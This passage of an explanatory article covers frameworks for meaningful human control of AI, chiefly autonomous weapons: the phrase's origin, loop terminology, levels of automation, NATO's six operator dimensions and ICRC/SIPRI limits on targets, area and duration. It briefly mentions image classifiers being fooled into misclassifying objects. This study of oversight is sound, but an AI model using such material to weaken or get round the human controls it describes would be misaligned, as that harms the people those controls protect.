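# Frameworks for Meaningful Human Control of AI Systems

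## The phrase "meaningful human control" and the ideas behind it

Meaningful human control is the demand that people, not machines, make the important decisions when an AI system acts, especially when it uses force. Having a person involved is not enough. A soldier who presses a button each time a screen turns red takes part in every shot but may not know what the weapon is firing at. Control is meaningful when it is strong enough to ensure lawful use, responsibility or safety. The phrase comes from arms control, and much of the writing on it still concerns weapons.

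### Where the phrase came from

Richard Moyes, who ran the small British disarmament organisation Article 36, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013 in an argument with his own government. A defence minister had just told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". In Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), Moyes compared that pledge with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. In the note, officials described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who then authorises the attack. They wrote that it would then be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, and that this would be legal provided the controlling system had properly assessed the legal principles.

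Moyes saw that a promise of human control alone excluded very little, because somebody always sets some of a mission's parameters, even for a weapon that does everything else by itself. So he asked for "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and listed its minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why a given object was proposed as a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows.

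The idea of human control of weapons predates 2013. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) found the words "human control" in a 2010 statement by experts on robot arms control and in a 2012 US Department of Defense directive. Moyes added the word "meaningful" and specified what humans should control.

The word "meaningful" sets a threshold for human control. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, derived it from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", has no substantive control. Human control is therefore necessary and has to be substantial. The premises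 don't specify how substantial, which is why critics such as Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, call "meaningful" too vague to use.

The object, "individual attacks", comes from the law of armed conflict, which requires a legal judgement on each attack. One attack may include several shots at several targets, but Article 36 (2016) argued in a background paper for UN delegates that it needs limits in space and time. Without them, a commander could approve a whole campaign based on a broad forecast of its results, even though individual strikes within it broke the law. A weapon should therefore not move from one attack to the next without a new human judgement.

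Heather Roff, who began working with Moyes on the idea in 2014, insisted ten years later that the control they had in mind consists of processes and rules that people set up and govern, not direct physical control over each use of a weapon. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, she pointed out that nobody physically controls an arrow after its release either. She also recalled that Moyes privately described the phrase as a "political concept", a means of getting states to the negotiating table.

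The phrase caught on as a political concept, but by 2014, UNIDIR noted, people were leaving off "over individual attacks", so one speaker might mean control over a weapon and another control over each strike. Human Rights Watch (2016) took it to mean control over the selection and engagement of targets. Researchers then applied the phrase to medicine, driverless cars and AI in general (Wood, 2026). Delegates at the UN talks came to prefer "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in their drafts, probably, Wood thinks, because some states found the older phrase too politicised. The older phrase is still used outside the drafts. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop the law of armed conflict, put it in the title of a statement to states in November 2026.

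### Weapons, loops and the law of armed conflict

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes how these weapons work. Sensors measure heat, shape, speed or a radar signal. The system compares the readings with a general "target profile", such as the outline of a type of tank, and a match triggers the strike. The user therefore cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when, or where.

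Such a weapon need not contain any AI. The ICRC counts mines as a simple example, and also includes some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears, and the guns on warships that shoot down incoming missiles. The definition excludes aircraft that steer themselves but leave the choice of target to a person. It also excludes software that only recommends targets, although such software still raises the question of how much the person really controls. The UN's expert group on these weapons, the GGE on LAWS, uses a similar definition. Under its working draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), a weapon stays in the category even when a human operator has set the target parameters.

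Engineers and officers often describe a person's role in relation to a loop, the cycle in which a system senses, selects and acts. If a ship's gun tracks a missile but waits for a sailor to approve every shot, the sailor is in the loop, and the gun is not an autonomous weapon in that mode. If the gun fires by itself while the sailor watches and can override it, the sailor is on the loop. A system is off the loop when no one can intervene after activation, as with a munition that has no radio link. According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons now in service have a human supervisor who can intervene.

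Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, matter throughout the debate. The rule of distinction allows attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carried troops for a while but is protected again because it has gone back to carrying civilians by the time of the strike. The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks in which the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. A commander may not kill dozens of people in a market to destroy one parked army truck. The rule of precautions requires those who plan an attack to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians and call off the attack if the facts change. For example, a crew must hold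 its fire if it learns that the "barracks" it is targeting is now a school.

### What control is for

People who demand human control want it for different reasons, and the reasons do not always call for the same thing.

Diplomats discuss lawful use the most. Applying the three rules requires judging particular circumstances, and no formula determines when civilian harm becomes excessive. The ICRC holds that humans must make this judgement and cannot delegate it to a machine process. An autonomous weapon makes the judgement harder because its user does not know the specific target. The commander has to assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, which is feasible only within tight limits.

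The British doctrine note of 2011, by contrast, treated distinction and proportionality as difficult problems that some form of artificial intelligence might solve, perhaps in less than 15 years. Article 36 replied that a machine never applies the law, however well it performs, because it only runs a process and the law is addressed to the people who start that process. Better AI would not weaken this argument, which concerns who bears the duty rather than who makes fewer mistakes. But the argument does not settle how close to the moment of impact a person must judge an attack, or how much that person has to know.

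Responsibility is a separate concern. Suppose a munition that relies on machine learning strikes an ambulance. The programmers could not foresee the error, the commander relied on tests that the weapon had passed, and the operator had no means of stopping it. Each has a reasonable excuse, and no court can punish the munition. This is a responsibility gap, a harm that a machine causes and for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 when writing about learning machines whose behaviour neither maker nor user can predict. States can still make somebody legally responsible, and the UN draft contains the principle that responsibility cannot pass to machines. Such a law settles who pays compensation or stands trial, but it does not make the blame fair if that person had no real chance to prevent the harm. Human control therefore has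 to give people enough knowledge and power to act otherwise.

Another reason for human control is human dignity. On this view, it is wrong for a machine to select a human being for death, even if it selects correctly, because no person has considered the life at stake and the victim counts only as a match to a profile. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, argues along these lines for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Roff raises the opposite concern, that a rule favouring an unguided mortar over a more accurate system merely because a human fired the mortar could lead to more deaths. People disagree on moral grounds about how much weight dignity should carry against lives saved, and measuring a weapon's performance will not resolve that disagreement.

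The remaining purpose is safety and performance, which is usually the main one in cars and hospitals. People notice when a situation has drifted from what the designers expected, and they can stop a system that has gone wrong. Commanders share this interest, since a weapon that strikes the wrong target wastes the attack as well as doing harm. But this is also the purpose that more human involvement can defeat. For example, a ship's crew that must approve each shot at a salvo of fast missiles may respond too slowly to save the ship. In 2014, UNIDIR asked how people could keep control when machines outpace them or an enemy jams the radio link.

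### From one scale to several dimensions

In 1978, long before Moyes, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. Its scale of ten levels of automation describes how much of a task a person keeps, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. The levels are listed below in slightly simplified form.

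| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job, up to handing it over for execution |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
| 3 | The computer also suggests an option, which the person is free to ignore |
| 4 | The computer selects an action; the person may or may not take it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and performs it if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the person in good time to stop it |
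| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports afterwards |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only on request |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and determines whether to report |
| 10 | The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report |

The loop terms are a coarser version of the same scale. A person in the loop sits at level 5 or below, a person on the loop at about level 6, and an off-the-loop system above that. The levels are useful for comparing designs, but they cover only who selects, who acts and who gets told.

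Suppose two officers approve strikes that a computer proposes. One has twenty minutes for each proposal, live video of the site, a map of the surrounding buildings and a written explanation of why the software chose that vehicle. The other has twenty seconds, a set of coordinates and a confidence score, with forty more proposals waiting. No strike happens until the officer approves it, so both work at level 5. If the software mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier, the first officer will probably catch the error, but the second has no information that would reveal it, so their approval is only a formality.

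The scale can even put cases in the wrong order. A munition that no one can recall, but that can strike only warships and is released for ten minutes over a small, closely watched stretch of sea, belongs near the top of the scale. Yet its commander may have a far better idea of what will be hit than the hurried officer at level 5. Article 36 explained in 2016 that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer period of independent operation make the outcome harder to predict and so reduce control. The ten levels include neither area nor duration.

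A framework for meaningful human control replaces the single line with a set of separate conditions, which an assessor uses together to judge whether, or how far, people control a system. Each condition is a dimension that a system can meet to a greater or lesser degree. One dimension is the time a person has to decide. Another is the power to stop the system, without which even an hour to think is worth little. A threshold is the degree that counts as enough, and it varies with the use. Twenty seconds may be enough time to respond to a missile approaching a warship at sea, but far too little to decide whether to strike a house.

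Frameworks for meaningful human control fall into four families, which differ mainly in where they locate control. One, which includes a set of six dimensions from NATO research, starts from the operator and what they can know and do. Another, associated with the ICRC and arms control researchers, starts from the weapon and limits its targets, the area and duration of its use, and the surroundings in which anyone may use it. A third, philosophical family requires that the system's behaviour respond to the relevant human reasons and that its actions be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. The fourth focuses on the control that engineers, lawyers, planners and commanders across an organisation exercise before the system acts.

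## Control as what the operator can know and do: NATO's six dimensions

*An Exploration of Maintaining Human Control in AI Enabled Systems* (2019), by Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher, sets out a framework for human control from the operator's point of view. They wrote it for a NATO Science and Technology Organization (STO) exploratory team that wanted to clarify ambiguous terms such as "meaningful human control". Boardman works at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the British Ministry of Defence, so the framework comes from people who help armed forces build and use AI. It covers military AI in general, from weapons to planning software.

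### How the team built the framework

The team reviewed the literature and drew on design principles from aviation, where automation had arrived decades earlier and pilots had sometimes lost track of what the autopilot was doing. In 1991 Charles Billings, a NASA scientist, set out principles for human-centred cockpit automation. He held that pilots must be in command, that they must be involved to be in command, and that they must be informed to be involved. He also held that the automation must behave predictably. The six dimensions place similar demands on military AI and treat time as a separate condition.

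Boardman and Butcher wrote a working description of human control instead of a definition, which would have had to settle which systems count as controlled. States had argued about that for years without agreeing even on the words. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish later listed some of the wordings in use. Their five adjectives, from "substantive" to "sufficient", and nine nouns, including "involvement", "supervision", "judgment" and "agency", combine into 45 phrases.

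In the working description, human control is "the ability to make timely, informed choices to influence AI-based systems" so as to get the best possible operational outcomes. Each of the six dimensions corresponds to a word in this description. "Timely" corresponds to the time a person has to decide. "Informed" covers three dimensions: understanding the situation, understanding the system and being able to predict its behaviour. "Choices" requires freedom of choice, and "influence" requires some ability to affect what the system does.

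### The six dimensions

A system can meet each dimension to any degree between two extremes, and the degree can change during a mission. To illustrate the extremes, suppose an army officer supervises six driverless supply trucks from a base some way behind the front line.

**Freedom of choice** is how freely the user can choose among all possible courses of action. At one extreme, the planning software presents a single route and the officer can only accept it. At the other, she can pick any road, send the trucks in pairs, hold them until dark or cancel the run.

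Boardman and Butcher describe four ways in which this freedom narrows. The software can narrow it directly by blocking every road it rates as unsafe, or indirectly by listing all twelve routes but showing one in green at the top and putting the details of the others three menus down. Culture can narrow it even if the officer has full authority to overrule the software. Perhaps nobody in her unit does so, because the last person who tried lost a truck and had to explain it to the colonel. Workload can also leave her no real choice. If she is answering the radio and following two other convoys as well, she will take the first route that looks passable. An engineer who inspected the software would find the blocked roads and perhaps the details hidden in menus, but not the unit's culture or the officer's workload.

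Boardman and Butcher point out that complete freedom is not always desirable. Some American F-16 fighters have a system that takes over and pulls up when the pilot, who may have passed out, is about to fly into the ground. The pilot loses only an option that almost no one would want. Similarly, trucks that cannot enter a hospital compound protect an exhausted officer from a mistake she would regret. But whoever sets such a limit decides for the operator, and may decide wrongly. If the only road out of a burning town runs past the hospital, the limit removes the option the officer needs.

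**Ability to affect the system's behaviour** depends on the functions that the system gives its user. At the low end, the officer can only watch the trucks on a map. At the high end, she can stop any truck, reroute it, drive it remotely or change the rules it follows. This differs from freedom of choice, because she may have many good options but no working radio link to the trucks. Boardman and Butcher also count influence in advance, so a system that nobody can contact after launch can still score above zero. For example, if the officer forbids the trucks to leave the paved road or to move after 6 p.m., she has affected their behaviour even if she cannot reach them later.

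**Time to decide** must be long enough for the operator to take in the information, make a decision and carry it out. If a truck reports a damaged bridge two seconds before it must brake, the officer has no time to do this. If it reports the bridge ten minutes ahead, she can look at the pictures, call an engineer and choose another crossing. But ten minutes would be far too short to find out whether the people camped beside the bridge were soldiers or refugees.

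**Situation understanding** is the operator's grasp of what is happening where the system acts. The officer might have only yesterday's map, or she might have live video and reports from troops along the road. Her understanding has to be accurate enough for an informed choice, which depends more on the relevance of her information than on its quantity. She needs to know that a column of refugees has just turned onto the road, but not the height of every building. Extra video feeds can even hinder her understanding if she has to search six screens to find the refugees.

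**System understanding** is how well she understands the trucks themselves, which can be poor even when she knows the road well. It covers their current state, the source and quality of their information, and the reasons for the software's recommendations. With little understanding she sees only six green dots, while with a lot she knows that mud has covered the fourth truck's camera, that the truck is steering by a stored map from March, and that the software recommends the river road because its settings favour speed over cover.

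**Ability to predict behaviour** concerns what the system will do in different circumstances, including how it will respond to its physical environment, such as snow that hides the edge of the road, and its information environment, such as a false satellite signal. At one extreme the officer has no idea what a truck will do at an improvised checkpoint, and at the other she can say that it will stop twenty metres short, wait a minute and call her. An operator may be able to predict behaviour without system understanding. An experienced operator, for example, may know what the trucks will do without being able to explain why, but this knowledge comes from familiar conditions and may fail when conditions change. Conversely, an operator who knows the exact state of a machine-learning system may still be unable to say how it will classify the next object.

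The framework gives no formula for combining the six dimensions. Averaging them would be a bad choice, because an operator with full marks on five dimensions but no ability to affect the system would score about 83 per cent while controlling nothing. The working description suggests a stricter reading, in which a person needs some of each dimension and a high score on one cannot make up for a very low score on another. Improving one dimension can also weaken another. Every extra option or screen takes time to consider, so a designer who improves freedom of choice or situation understanding may leave the operator too little time to act.

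### Meaningful control and effective control

Boardman and Butcher distinguish two purposes of human control that discussions often conflate. They call control "meaningful" when it serves compliance with law and ethics, and "effective" when it serves performance and risk management. Their use of "meaningful" is narrower than the common one, which often includes safety.

The two purposes often call for the same thing, but they can conflict. An artillery officer who knows what stands at a set of coordinates is less likely to shell a clinic or waste shells on an empty field. Now suppose the battery uses software to recommend targets, and enemy guns can locate it within minutes of its first shot. To speed it up, designers reduce the officer's screen to one recommended target and a confirm button. The battery fires and moves sooner and loses fewer people, so control is more effective by one measure.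 But the officer can no longer see the clinic next to the target and has no basis for judging whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

Measures meant to ensure meaningful control can also cause harm. If three officers must confirm each target separately, the battery has to stay in place longer while the enemy searches for it. The delay may not help civilians either, because a street that was empty when the first officer looked may have filled up by the time the third confirms.

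The same six dimensions apply to both purposes, but the thresholds can differ. Ten seconds might be enough to check that the coordinates are correct but far too little to weigh the danger to the clinic. The framework does not specify which threshold should prevail. The law of armed conflict partly resolves this, since a commander cannot set aside the duty to take precautions in order to fire faster. Beyond that legal minimum, armed forces have to decide how much speed they will give up for a more careful decision.

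### From dimensions to system requirements

An engineer cannot build to a phrase like "sufficient situation understanding". Armed forces buying equipment write system requirements, which state what the product must do. Designers work from these requirements, and the buyer later tests the product against them. The NATO research group HFM-330 drafted example requirements for each dimension, and Boardman and McNeish published them. All the examples assume "appropriately trained" people, and most contain a phrase in square brackets that each project has to replace with a measurable criterion.

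| Dimension | What the system must provide, in shortened form | Blank to fill |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Enough choice for a person to affect the system's behaviour | [sufficient freedom of choice] |
| Ability to affect behaviour | Functions for changing the system's behaviour | [sufficient functionality] |
| | A means of constraining its effects, for example by time, area or permitted actions | none |
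| Time to decide | Time to understand the situation and the system's state, predict its behaviour, decide and act | [sufficient time] |
| Situation understanding | Information for understanding the current situation | [sufficiently accurate] |
| | Information for understanding the likely situation while the system acts unsupervised | [sufficiently accurate] |
| System understanding | Information for understanding the system's state | [sufficiently accurate] |
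| Ability to predict behaviour | Information for predicting behaviour in the given situation and conditions | [sufficient accuracy] |
| | Training environments in which staff can learn the system's behaviour and limits | none |

Boardman and McNeish say a requirement must be unambiguous, necessary, and testable or measurable, so the sentences with blanks are templates that become requirements only when somebody fills them in. Thresholds vary with the use, and no single number could fill a blank for both a supply truck and an air strike. That is a reason to have blanks, although critics can treat them as evidence that the concept is vague.

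The drafts lose some of the dimensions' content. System understanding originally included the quality of the system's information and the reasons for its recommendations, but the requirement mentions only the system's state. A truck display showing position, fuel and driving mode could satisfy it without showing why the software chose the river road. The freedom requirement is similarly limited, because a contractor can unblock the roads and redesign the menus but cannot change how a colonel treats officers who overrule the software. The training stipulation also moves some of the burden from the designer to the army, because a confusing display might pass if the operators had trained on it long enough.

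### Filling in one blank

Boardman and McNeish expect many of the acceptance tests to involve users working in live or simulated conditions. The invented example below shows what such a test might look like for the blank on predicting behaviour.

The army lists five things one of its trucks may do when it meets an obstacle: stop, go around, turn back, call the supervisor or drive on. Testers build 100 simulated encounters, 20 for each behaviour, and include darkness, heavy rain and false satellite positions. Ten officers who have completed the normal training go through all 100. Shortly before the truck reacts, the simulation freezes and the officer writes down which behaviour they expect. The simulation then continues, and the testers record whether the officer was right. Human factors researchers already use such freezes to measure how well pilots and controllers understand a situation.

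The test yields 1,000 predictions. To pass, the officers must get at least 90 per cent right overall, and each officer must get at least 80 per cent right. The army requires 98 per cent for the encounters in which the truck drives on, because an officer who wrongly expects it to stop may fail to intervene before it hits someone. The officers can therefore make at most four mistakes in the 200 predictions of that type. The blank for "[sufficient accuracy]" now contains these three percentages and a description of the test.

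Because the test includes equal numbers of each behaviour, an officer who writes "drives on" every time scores only 20 per cent. If the trucks drove on in 90 of every 100 real encounters and the test copied that proportion, the same answers would score 90 per cent.

Officers' predictions of rare and dangerous behaviour are harder to test. To be 95 per cent confident that officers mispredict a behaviour less than 5 per cent of the time, testers need 59 correct predictions in a row, because officers with a true error rate of 5 per cent would achieve that with a probability of 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5 per cent. To show an error rate below 1 per cent with the same confidence, they need 299 in a row. These numbers are enough only if the predictions are independent, so 299 answers from one officer, or about one scene, would be much weaker evidence.

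The pass mark makes the requirement testable but does not show that it is strict enough. If the trucks drive on at 500 obstacles a month, a 2 per cent error rate means that the supervisor expects something else about ten times. Whether ten is acceptable depends on how often people are standing in the road, and somebody has to make that judgement before writing 98 per cent into the contract. A failed test would also not identify the cause. The display might be poor, the training too short or the truck erratic, and only the first two can be fixed without changing the truck.

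### What the follow-on group added

NATO continued the work through a workshop, HFM-322, and a research group, HFM-330, which drafted the requirements. HFM-330 worked for about four years and had members from countries including the United States, the Netherlands, Germany, France, Sweden and Australia. The earlier working description had mentioned only the best operational outcome. HFM-330 revised it to say that people must be able to make informed choices in time to bring about a desired effect or prevent an undesired one, whether immediate or in the future.

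The group's final report, NATO STO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025), classifies control by who exercises it, when, and over what. This classification appears under the heading "Dimensions of Control", but its categories are kinds of control, while the six dimensions describe how much control a person has.

Supervisors exercise real-time control when they watch a system and intervene, and prior control when they set its limits before it acts. Boardman and McNeish explain that real-time supervision is sometimes impossible or undesirable because radio links are lost, attacks are too fast for a human response, there are more systems than people can supervise, or there is more information than anyone can process. In such cases prior control may be the only kind available. Planners can restrict the time, area and actions of a mission, program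 responses to particular situations and specify when the system must abort. For this to count as meaningful control, they also have to foresee the legal and moral problems that might come up.

The report also distinguishes single from distributed control. A lone officer who steers one truck has single control. Control is distributed if a commander sets the area, a planner chooses the route, a technician loads the map and the officer can only press stop. The six dimensions are harder to apply to distributed control because each person may hold a different part of what control requires. The technician knows that the map is old, while the officer knows about the refugees and has the stop button. Together they know enough to prevent an accident, but only if the officer learns about the map in time. Frameworks that trace control across a whole organisation address this problem.

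Control over the system may also be direct or indirect. The officer controls a truck directly when she orders it to halt. She controls it indirectly when she has engineers close a road, so that the truck's software reroutes it. Boardman and McNeish likewise note that commanders can control a system's effects through non-technical means, by deciding where, when and how to use it.

This classification helps apply the six dimensions to a system that nobody can supervise. If control is prior, the operator still needs situation understanding, but of a situation that has not happened yet. One of the example requirements allows for this by covering the likely future situation "during which the system will act outside of human supervision". Planners may have hours to decide instead of seconds, which improves the score for time, but they have to rely on a forecast.

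The report also divides AI into three generations. The first is planning, search and control algorithms, the second is deep learning, and the third is generative AI. This distinction especially affects system understanding. An engineer can usually trace a planning algorithm's choice of route back to the scores it assigned to each road. A deep-learning system's output depends on a very large number of learned values, so it is much harder to tell an operator why the system mistook a shadow for a ditch.

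According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, HFM-330 concluded that meaningful human control is part of a system of people, organisations and technology that needs attention for as long as the AI is in use, not a single feature that a manufacturer can install. The group's report describes 17 methods for securing it, which range from design guidelines to measures of situational awareness and training for organisations, as Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI* notes. The group does not expect any of them to work everywhere.

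The group relates the methods to one another using a "holistic bowtie model", which several of its members had presented with other researchers in a book chapter, *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024). The model places the operator and the machine within organisations and societies, and these within still larger systems such as the Earth and space. This corrects a weakness of the six dimensions, which make it easy to concentrate on one person at one screen. The colonel who punishes officers for overruling the software belongs to the organisational level, where a change of policy would help more than a better display. However, as the model widens, it becomes less useful to a project that must decide how many seconds an operator needs.

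### What remains unvalidated and unmeasured

Boardman and Butcher acknowledged that the dimensions still needed validation. They derived the dimensions from the literature and from aviation, where informed pilots and predictable automation have a long record. These sources make the list plausible, but do not establish that six is the right number or that operators who score well on all six make fewer unlawful or harmful decisions. Researchers could test this by giving trained crews the same missions with different amounts of time, information and authority, and comparing their errors.

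Measurement is still at an early stage too. Boardman and McNeish say researchers have significant work to do on methods for the different phases of a system's life. In its summary of the symposium where they presented their paper, NATO STO called for "robust evaluation metrics" for meaningful human control. Some dimensions are much easier to measure than others. Testers can time a decision and score predictions in a simulator, but they would struggle to quantify how free an officer feels to disagree with a machine her superiors trust.

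Combined systems pose a further problem, because control over each part does not guarantee control over the whole. Suppose the six trucks share the road with driverless ambulances from another unit, and both fleets give way to any vehicle that has stopped. Each supervisor understands her own fleet and can predict what it will do alone. At a narrow bridge, a truck and an ambulance each stop for the other, the vehicles behind them stop too, and the wounded wait in the queue. Boardman and McNeish warn that such interactions can produce behaviour nobody anticipated, and that people can lose control of the combined system while still controlling every component.

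They also leave open how to reassess control during an operation. Boardman and Butcher had argued that control must adapt when the surroundings or the chain of command change, or an AI system adapts. An army might spend months establishing that its officers can supervise six trucks on open roads in daylight. If the front then moves into a city and the same officers receive twelve trucks with retrained software, the old results no longer apply, and the commander may have only an afternoon to find out whether the officers can still control the trucks.

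## Control as limits on the weapon and its use

The NATO researchers started with a person at a screen. Lawyers, arms control researchers and humanitarian organisations more often start with the attack, because the law of armed conflict regulates attacks. Commanders can settle most of the resulting conditions before launch, so this approach also covers munitions that nobody can contact afterwards.

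### Conditions for controlling an attack

In their 2016 paper for UN delegates, Roff and Moyes asked what gives people control over any technology and then applied the answer to weapons. They named four elements:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use
- timely human action and a potential for timely intervention
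- accountability to a certain standard

Predictability depends on the place as well as the machine. A missile that homes in on hot engines is fairly predictable over open sea but much less so over a motorway. Reliable technology should also fail gently, as when a drone that loses its satellite signal lands instead of flying on. Transparency means that operators can find out what the system was trying to do and why. A person has to start the weapon while the information behind the decision is still current, but Roff and Moyes accept that another system or process may have to intervene later when a weapon works faster than people can. For them, "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days.

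Accountability works before a strike as well as after it, because people who expect to answer for a strike have a reason to check it. Roff and Moyes therefore want control before a war, through design, purchasing and training, during attacks, and in the investigations that follow. But the measures before and after an attack do not replace control over each attack, which has to exist at the lowest level where somebody must make a legal judgement. Roff and Moyes leave open how much of each element is sufficient, which they consider a political choice.

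Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, began instead with weapons already in service. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have seconds to decide and knows only what sensors and computers report. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that fire by themselves at incoming rockets, missiles or planes while a person supervises. Horowitz and Scharre held that people control the weapons in all these cases, and looked for what the cases have in common. They arrived at three components:

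- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- Operators have enough information to ensure that what they do is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
- The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, ensure effective control over its use.

The component on design, testing and training addresses otherwise lawful weapons that are dangerous when they fail. Horowitz and Scharre cite the American Patriot air defence system, which mistakenly shot down two coalition aircraft in Iraq in 2003, killing the pilots.

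They rejected a stricter standard from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which in 2014 demanded full awareness of the target area and a means of quickly aborting an attack. They replied that commanders have lacked full awareness since the invention of the catapult, and that a rock can't be recalled once thrown. But a rock lands within seconds, roughly where the thrower aimed it. A loitering munition may pick its target hours after launch, so the inability to recall it matters far more. A standard based on weapons in service also carries over any flaws in current practice, and Roff and Moyes left open how far that practice should set expectations.

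### Limits on targets, places and time

Researchers at the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) arranged the conditions in a grid. As Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* recounts, a speaker at an iPRAW event in 2018 said that people need situational understanding, which covers both the weapon and its surroundings, and the option to intervene. Engineers can provide for these through control by design, meaning technical features such as the interface. Armed forces can provide for them through control in use, meaning procedures. An automatic gun on a patrol ship might fill the grid like this:

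| | Control by design | Control in use |
|---|---|---|
| Situational understanding | The display shows every object the gun is tracking and which sensor found it | Two sailors watch the display and compare it with the lookout's reports |
| Intervention | A switch stops the gun within a second | Standing orders let either sailor use the switch without asking the captain |

The grid helps find mismatches. For example, the one-second switch is of little use if the sailors have to ask the captain first and the captain takes a minute to answer.

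iPRAW's *Focus on Human Control* (2019) also examines how the operational context affects control. iPRAW told UN delegates that a counterattack on the source of enemy fire requires somebody to understand the situation at that spot and make a legal judgement before using force. The same function in another setting, such as shooting down the incoming shell, may call for a different type of control.

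The most detailed list of measures comes from a joint project of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, require the users of an autonomous weapon to have reasonable certainty about its effects in the specific environment, and to exercise judgement and intent in each attack. Three types of control serve these ends:

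- Controls on the weapon's parameters of use limit the type of target, the task, the area and duration of operation, and the weapon's effects. They also include fail-safe mechanisms, such as self-destruction when the munition leaves its area.
- Controls on the environment keep civilians and protected objects away. Navies can declare exclusion zones, and armies can put up barriers and warning signs.
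- Controls through human–machine interaction let trained users supervise the weapon and intervene. This takes a communication link and a display that people can understand.

Boulanin and colleagues want to combine the three types of limit because each has gaps. A target profile contains only technical features, so a tank whose crew is surrendering still matches it. Fences and warnings may keep people out of an area of desert, but an army can rarely empty a town. A supervisor's command may take from milliseconds to minutes to reach the weapon. The right mix depends on how predictable the environment is, how complex the weapon is and what its users understand. UNIDIR's *Human Machine Interfaces* (2022) reports that experts widely regarded the three types as practical limits on autonomous weapons.

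In May 2021 the ICRC proposed legally binding rules along these lines. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and all those that target people. For the rest it proposed limits on:

- targets, for example only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and not trucks that a farmer might also drive
- duration, so that the situation has little time to change after the commander's judgement
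- area, so that the commander can know what is there
- scale, so that one decision does not set off a long series of strikes

It added that armies should use such weapons only in certain situations, such as where no civilians are present, and only when a human supervises and can intervene. UN delegates included similar limits in their July 2024 draft, along with a limit on the number of engagements. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) supported these limits but cautioned against treating an off switch or a self-destruct mechanism as a solution in itself.

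### Why one standard may not fit every weapon

The ICRC's proposal treats weapons that target people differently from those that target objects. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) give a general argument for such distinctions and derive three roles that a human must always keep.

The human's role as a "fail-safe actor" is to prevent a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm. Researchers have made image-recognition systems mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A weapon might therefore make fewer errors than soldiers on average and still make some that no soldier would. Human control reduces errors overall only if the human catches more than they introduce by overruling the machine when it is right, and whether this holds will vary from one use to another.

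The human serves as an "accountability attractor", someone who can fairly face criminal charges if an attack breaks the law. International criminal law generally requires intent or knowledge, and a commander surprised by the weapon can plausibly deny both. Amoroso and Tamburrini do not think state compensation would fill this gap, because it repairs damage but does not condemn the act or punish the person who committed it, as a criminal trial does.

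As a "moral agency enactor", the human ensures that a moral agent, not an artefact, makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. This role is based on the argument from human dignity.

Amoroso and Tamburrini then test several uniform standards against the three roles. The Dutch government considered control sufficient if commanders exercised it while planning an attack. That may be enough for a bunker in a known location, but not for Israel's Harpy NG, a munition that can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours. In that time, the enemy can move a mobile radar next to a school. A ban on all autonomy is too strict because it would outlaw systems such as Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets and has caused little controversy. Supervision with a veto suits such defences, but in fast attacks the supervisor has only an illusion of control.

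They propose rules of the form "if the weapon has this task, these surroundings and these capabilities, then it needs this level of control". The levels are slightly modified from those in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018), which Sharkey adapted from research on supervisory control.

| Level | Who selects and attacks | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept it |
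|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | Everywhere |
| 3 | A program selects targets and a person must approve them before the attack | If states agree, for targets that people chose during planning, or for attacks on people in places without civilians, such as the high seas |
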